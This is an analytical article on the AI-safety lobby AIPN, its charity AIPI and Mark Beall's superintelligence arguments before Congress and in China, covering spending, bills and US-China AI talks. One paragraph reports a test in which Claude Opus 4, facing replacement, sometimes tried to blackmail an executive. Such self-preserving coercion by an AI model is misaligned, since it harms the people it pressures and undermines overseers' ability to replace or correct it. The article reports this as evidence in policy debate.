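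Only part of this counts as lobbying in the federal disclosures. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, counted $349,000 over the first three quarters of 2025, with $264,000 reported by AIPN itself and $85,000 by Skyline. The true figure may be lower, because organisations that file for themselves are supposed to include what they pay outside firms, so adding the two could count Skyline's fees twice. Skyline's reported total later reached $130,000 over four filings, according to Congress.wiki.

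Anthropic, the AI company, spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, Quartz (2026) reported. Its 2025 total is about nine times what Legis1 counted for AIPN's first three quarters. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among Anthropic's lobbying subjects, and AIPN lobbies on both, so the two aren't straightforward opponents. But with its larger budget, Anthropic can do much more than AIPN to influence what "safety standards" come to mean.

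The charity, AIPI, is growing faster than the lobby. It spent $1.12 million in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, with roughly 55% for core staff and 25% for polling, research and events. When it published its appeal, it held about $1.8 million, less than half of what it needed. Its main named funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. AIPI put the fund's support over twelve months at about $2.3 million, but the two grants it listed, of $200,000 and $1.435 million, total $1.635 million. There may have been a third grant, or the $2.3 million figure may be a mistake. AIPI also receives money from individuals.

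### The bills

Lobbying reports list the bills a group has lobbied on but not the side it took. AIPN's side is easy to guess in most cases, because Starr named data centre security and transparency rules for developers among its goals. The report for April to June 2026 covers these areas, among others:

- **Security:** the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries, and the monitoring of AGI development abroad.
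- **Testing:** the AI Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced systems, and the VET AI Act, on guidelines for outside audits.
- **Disclosure:** the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act.
- **Chips:** the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act and six other bills on export controls or their enforcement.
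- **Federal money:** funds for research on aligning and controlling AI, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which AIPN wanted Congress to write into law.

Apart from the budget and annual defence bills, the report names 18 bills, eight of which concern chips and export controls. That is a large share for a group that presents itself as unusually focused on loss of control. The two subjects overlap, since controlling chips is one way to limit who can train the most powerful models. Export controls are also easier to ask Congress for, because a member worried about China can vote for them without holding any view on superintelligence.

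None of the 18 appears to have become law by the middle of 2026. AIPN listed every bill from its first-quarter report again in the second quarter, and it would have had little reason to list one that Congress had already passed. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were busy with almost everything except passing AI bills, and the Senate was in recess until the 14th. AIPN's best chance may be the annual defence authorisation bill, which it added to its list in the second quarter, because Congress passes one nearly every year and members often attach smaller measures to it.

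In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than anything on AIPN's list, proposing to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A ban with left-wing sponsors could make AIPN's requests look moderate. It could also turn superintelligence into a party issue, and Starr had named rapid partisan polarisation as one of the most likely reasons AIPN would fail.

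### The claim of "substantial credit"

In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, AIPI said that at the start of 2025 hardly anyone in Congress or close to it was talking about AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. By the time of the appeal, more than 30 members from both parties had engaged with these topics in public without dismissing them. AIPI's boldest claim is that it deserves "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift" in congressional attention.

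The count is plausible, but AIPI doesn't name the members. It also decides what counts as engaging, which might be anything from asking a serious question at a hearing to spending a year drafting a bill. AIPI gives no number for the comparison with early 2025, so the size of the change is uncertain, apart from any question about its cause.

AIPI's main evidence is Beall's testimony in June 2025, which it calls an inflection point. It quotes the AI newsletter Transformer, which wrote that lawmakers at the hearing had shown a "situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago". This supports the idea that Congress had changed, but it's weak evidence that the testimony caused the change, since members may have arrived already alert to the danger. AIPN's dinners may have helped alert them, though AIPI doesn't say whether any of these members had attended one.

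The members' own words are better evidence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of the committee's members. Some of this is politeness to a witness, and Beall wasn't the only one who testified. But Tokuda went on to ask about states losing control of their AI, the subject Beall had come to raise, so he deserves some credit for putting that discussion on the record.

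AIPI also mentions its staff's press appearances, an opinion piece that Beall co-wrote for the New York Post, and its polls, which it says found majorities in both parties in favour of AI safety rules. It says politicians received the polls well, but it doesn't name any who changed position because of them.

Several other things were pushing Congress the same way. Legis1 argues that DeepSeek, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, created bipartisan urgency about the spread of advanced AI. AI models kept improving, and the companies building them talked openly about AGI. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, reports more than 100 briefings for members and staff and over 195,000 messages from constituents to their representatives. AIPN held only two dozen dinners, though an evening with a member is probably worth more than a meeting with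 an aide.

Stewart, one of AIPN's lobbyists, also helped to launch Public First, according to Blavity, so if a Republican became interested after talking to him, both organisations could claim the success. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links that September's debate to recent cyber incidents and fears of developers losing control of their models. Those events came after AIPI made its claim, so this popular explanation can't account for the first 30 members, but the events will make any later increase much harder to credit to lobbying.

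AIPN and AIPI probably helped, but their evidence doesn't support "substantial credit." They could test the claim by publishing the 30 names with the date of each member's first serious public remark, next to the dates of AIPN's dinners. If members tended to speak up soon after a dinner, and similar members who hadn't been to one stayed quiet, the case would be fairly strong. Even then, the dinners may not be the cause, because members who accept such invitations are likely to be the ones who were already curious. Staff could help by saying where their bosses first heard the argument, and early drafts of bills or speeches might show whether any of the wording came from AIPN.

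## His argument about superintelligence and competition with China

Beall set out his views most fully in the early summer of 2025. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI dated 31 May, he told an audience of technologists that AGI matters more than competition with China. On 25 June he made a milder version of this argument to Congress, at the hearing recorded in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, also testified.

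### Two races

Beall told the committee that there are two AI races, although politicians usually speak of one, with China. The first is a race to use AI for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he thinks the United States can and should win it. The second is the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". In his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he concluded that nobody can win this second race and that countries can only survive it.

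Beall explains the reasoning behind that conclusion more clearly in the talk. He argues that nobody yet knows how to build very advanced AI that people can reliably steer, and that no army or firewall could stop a superintelligence that escaped control. Building one first would therefore not be a victory, and two rivals who understood this would both want to wait until they could control it.

The argument depends on its first step, which Beall supported mostly by citing worried experts. His written statement referred to Nobel laureates "in physics and computer science", but there is no Nobel Prize in computer science. When he spoke, he corrected this to Turing Award winners. He also said that the people building these systems were buying remote bunkers, but the only evidence for this at the hearing was a reported remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about wanting to build one.

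Clark told the committee about a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 work at a fictional company, where emails implied that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive. Models from other major labs did similar things in tests. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial, and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. The test is better evidence of a control problem than bunkers are, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape.

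### Protect, promote, prepare

Beall's programme has three parts, and at the hearing he attached specific measures to each.

- **Protect** means keeping American technology away from China's military. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers got 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. He backed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on such chips, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through cloud services.
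- **Promote** means building and using AI faster: less regulation, quicker adoption by soldiers and intelligence officers, and exports of American AI to allies before they have to settle for China's.
- **Prepare** means finding out how dangerous the systems are and planning for the worst. Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test for loss of control and weaponization. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted narrow talks with China about limits.

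He had gone much further in the talk. The table compares the talk with the statement he submitted and his spoken remarks, including his answers to questions.

| | Talk, 31 May | Written statement | Hearing, 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | A "grand bargain" and an AGI treaty | Perhaps a treaty, if verification works | Narrow talks on limits, if verification works |
| Publishing model weights | A threshold above which nobody may publish them | Nothing | An urgent question for Congress |
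| Cloud computing | Identity checks on customers | Nothing | A block on China's remote access to restricted chips |
| Classified testing | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Research on making AI do what people intend | Funding to match the Manhattan Project | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nationalization | An option to plan for | Nothing | Nothing |

Beall called nationalization an "unthinkable truth" that libertarians like himself would hate to consider. He thought the government might have to run a Manhattan-style project that allies could buy into if AGI threatened the constitutional order or gave someone more power than the usual checks and balances could contain.

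He also dropped most of a long passage about war. In the talk, he worried that a country facing permanent defeat in the race might strike first by bombing data centres, sabotaging training runs or assassinating researchers. He wanted the United States and Britain to be ready to deter such attacks, and called for faster work on President Trump's Golden Dome missile defence. At the hearing, he touched on the subject only in an answer about strategic stability, when he said that AI might invent new missiles or missile defences and upset the military balance.

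The change from an *AGI* treaty to possible limits on *superintelligence* may be the most important one. Companies were openly trying to build AGI within a few years, so a treaty on it would affect their main business plans. Limits on superintelligence sound further off and are easier to support. But Beall used the two words almost interchangeably in the talk, so he may not have meant to weaken his position.

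Time and audience surely explain some of the softening. He had a few minutes in front of a committee that exists to compete with China, whereas many of the technologists already shared his fears. The treaty and the line about survival were in the statement he submitted, so he wasn't hiding his views. But he left both out when he spoke, which made him sound more hawkish at the hearing than in writing.

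### Guardrails, jobs and the other witnesses

Representative Darin LaHood asked Beall whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Beall called it a tough question. He said thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but polls showed that the public wanted federal guardrails, so ideally Congress would pass rules that override state ones. He argued that light rules now could prevent an overreaction later. With nuclear power, he said, a "laissez-faire approach" had led to an accident and then to crushing regulation. That account is doubtful, because a federal agency had been licensing American reactors for two decades before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But his broader point, that a disaster can lead to panicky laws, doesn't depend on the nuclear example, and Clark made the same point. Clark also thought that states should keep the power to act if Congress failed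 to.

Beall was blunter about jobs than anyone else on the panel. Representative Ro Khanna was worried about young graduates, and Clark suggested collecting more data from AI companies. Beall said that many of these companies openly aim to replace all humans at all jobs. He feared that people would become "unemployable" as well as unemployed, and that promises of a universal basic income would end in "the gulag". He did not explain how one would lead to the other. The underlying worry is serious, since people whose work nobody needs may have little bargaining power with whoever pays them. But it is hard to reconcile with "promote", which would help the same companies move faster.

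Clark and Mahnken both described a single race. Clark's was a race to build powerful AI, which he thought someone could do by late 2026 or early 2027. He believed America had to build it first and make it safe. He saw no trade-off so far between speed and safety, and compared safety work to the airbags that help sell cars. As an Anthropic executive, Clark has an obvious interest in believing this. He may still be right about ordinary reliability, but his claim is harder to believe about a danger that would require a company to stop development.

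Mahnken was more worried that America would go too slowly. He said "absolutely" when asked whether too much attention to safety could slow America down. He also thought that international rules were a long way off because nobody knew how AI would develop.

The committee also mostly understood Beall to be describing a single race. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had raised the danger of rogue AI before any witness spoke, with a clip from *The Matrix*. But Ritchie Torres called for a Manhattan Project and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Dusty Johnson took from Beall's testimony that "we have got to win". Beall answered Johnson's question about data centres without disputing this conclusion, although it was close to the opposite of what he had written.

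### Can a country run only one of the races?

The members' confusion is understandable, because the same companies use the same chips and much the same models in both races. When the Pentagon or an ally buys an AI system, the money helps pay for training its successor. Beall warned in the talk against conflating the races and said America must dominate the first without causing a disaster in the second, but he didn't explain how.

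Some of "promote" would do little to speed up the second race. Teaching intelligence analysts to use existing models needs no new breakthrough. But developers can use power plants, data centres and looser rules directly for larger training runs. Clark told the committee that every frontier company had underestimated its need for computing power for two and a half years and kept buying more. In the talk, Beall suggested that the country might need 20 more deals like the administration's AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Developers would very likely use some of that new capacity in the second race.

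His best reply, given in his answer to LaHood, was that each country's speed relative to the other is what matters, so America can keep its lead by slowing China down. If export controls slow China enough, American companies can take more care without losing the lead. This is a good argument for pairing "protect" with safety rules, but it doesn't support deregulation and acceleration, which would use up the extra time the controls provided. It also assumes that the government would use the lead to be cautious, while most members at the hearing wanted to use it to win.

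Beall did offer one way to tell the races apart. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked him what red line China must not cross, he named AI that can build its own successors, and he called for government testing at that point. The line makes sense, because people could lose track of what they were building once AI did the designing. It would also have to apply to American companies, though Moran had asked only about China. AI is likely to take over research one task at a time, so companies could argue for months about whether they had reached the line.

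### Could a treaty work?

Beall himself raised one of the main objections to a treaty. He said in the talk that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, while AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. In his testimony, he made any deal conditional on "appropriate verification measures" but didn't say what they would be.

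Verification would most likely start with the chips. Torres pointed out that one Taiwanese company leads in making the most advanced chips and that only ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could try to count chips and watch the largest data centres. But if 100,000 chips can be smuggled into China in a year, as Beall's figure suggests, a government could probably hide enough for a large training run. China is also developing its own chips, which foreign suppliers can't count, and better algorithms would weaken a treaty based on chips just as they weaken Gladstone's proposed ceiling. Inspectors might therefore detect a huge project but would probably miss a modest one, and nobody knows which kind would produce a superintelligence.

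China's interest in a deal is just as uncertain. Mahnken went too far in suspecting that nobody in China was having a comparable conversation about the risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises Chinese authors who warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and who say that only China and the United States can lead the world toward rules. An official who had led AI policy toward China under President Biden raised a harder objection in Semafor in May 2026. The official thought that Beijing wouldn't "negotiate in good faith" because it wanted to catch up.

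Both could be right, since a government can fear losing control of AI and still want to overtake its rival first. Freezing both countries where they stand would preserve America's lead, which China would resist, and it would be very hard to persuade Washington to wait until China had caught up. Beall's message to Beijing makes the bargain harder still, because he wanted to tell China that America would beat it commercially and militarily, keep advanced chips from it, and also negotiate. He argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be so bad for both sides that none of this should matter. That argument can persuade Chinese leaders only if they think the danger is both real and near.

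### The lost lead and the 1,000 days

Beall said in the talk that China's recent breakthroughs had "erased our lead". But in his next sentence he said that DeepSeek's models matched what American ones could do some months earlier, which would mean the United States still had a short lead. Less than four weeks later, he told Congress how to maintain it.

Later evidence also counts against him. In May 2026, Chinese models had not yet matched the hacking skills of the best American ones, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected them to do so "soon". That November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind on chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but Clark had also told the committee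 that China was several years behind in making advanced chips.

The other claim was that America had perhaps three years, "or 1,000 days", before AGI forced it to act. Counted from the talk, the 1,000 days end on 25 February 2028, and more than half had passed by early December 2026. The number looks more reasonable now than it did then. Carnegie noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on banks. Beall's line about AI emptying every bank account is still an exaggeration, but officials now plan for a version of it. Early 2028 is no longer an unusual prediction for AGI, although some forecasters expect it much later. Because Beall said "perhaps", it would also be hard to fault him if the deadline passed without AGI.

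He ended the talk with the September 11 comparison behind his earlier "AI 9/11" remark. He said the attacks succeeded because of a failure of imagination, not a lack of data or expertise. The official commission also blamed a failure of imagination, along with failures of policy, capabilities and management. Beall's proposals are closer to the commission's longer list than to his own explanation, since data was the first thing he told Congress it needed.

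### Shanghai, Beijing and the official talks

Beall took the argument to China in April 2026. He was there from the 22nd to the 28th with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a retired FBI agent who had twice served on the National Security Council staff, and Karson Elmgren, a China researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They went as private experts and spoke about loss of control at the Shanghai Forum, at Fudan University, and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing.

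Beall, Elmgren and Kelly each had a different part, according to the article they wrote together. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint and stewardship. Elmgren explained technical ways to supervise AI, including layers of monitoring and using other AI systems as overseers. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people were losing control of a system.

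The three wrote that neither country could manage these risks alone and that common cause was "not a concession", a far more conciliatory tone than "America will out-compete you". A year earlier, Beall had wanted to end research partnerships between the University of California at Berkeley and Tsinghua University. The two positions are compatible if he objects to sharing AI capabilities but not warnings about risks, though methods for controlling AI can also make it more useful.

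The travellers concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They met officials, researchers and people from industry, but didn't name them or report what they said, so readers can't check the conclusion. They planned to continue at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

Official talks moved quickly after the trip, although the first round, in Geneva in 2024, had made no meaningful progress. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Bessent described the American aim as keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". That is a narrower problem than loss of control, and easier to agree on, because neither government wants terrorists to have such models. In July, Quartz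 (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks.

In September the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese version simply says "AI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both. The dialogue may therefore not be what Beall had asked Congress for, despite its name. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

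Bessent came closer to Beall's subject on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Beall had asked for an American testing programme, and shared methods might one day help with verification. But exchanging methods doesn't require either country to accept inspections by the other or hold back a model that fails its tests.

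When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Beall had raised a related concern, telling the committee that the country needed a clear position on lethal autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

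"Protect" has advanced unevenly alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, a loophole Beall had called urgent in 2025. But Washington still lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. According to a Fudan University analysis in May, American companies want the revenue from such sales, while officials fear that Chinese engineers will use the chips to narrow the gap.
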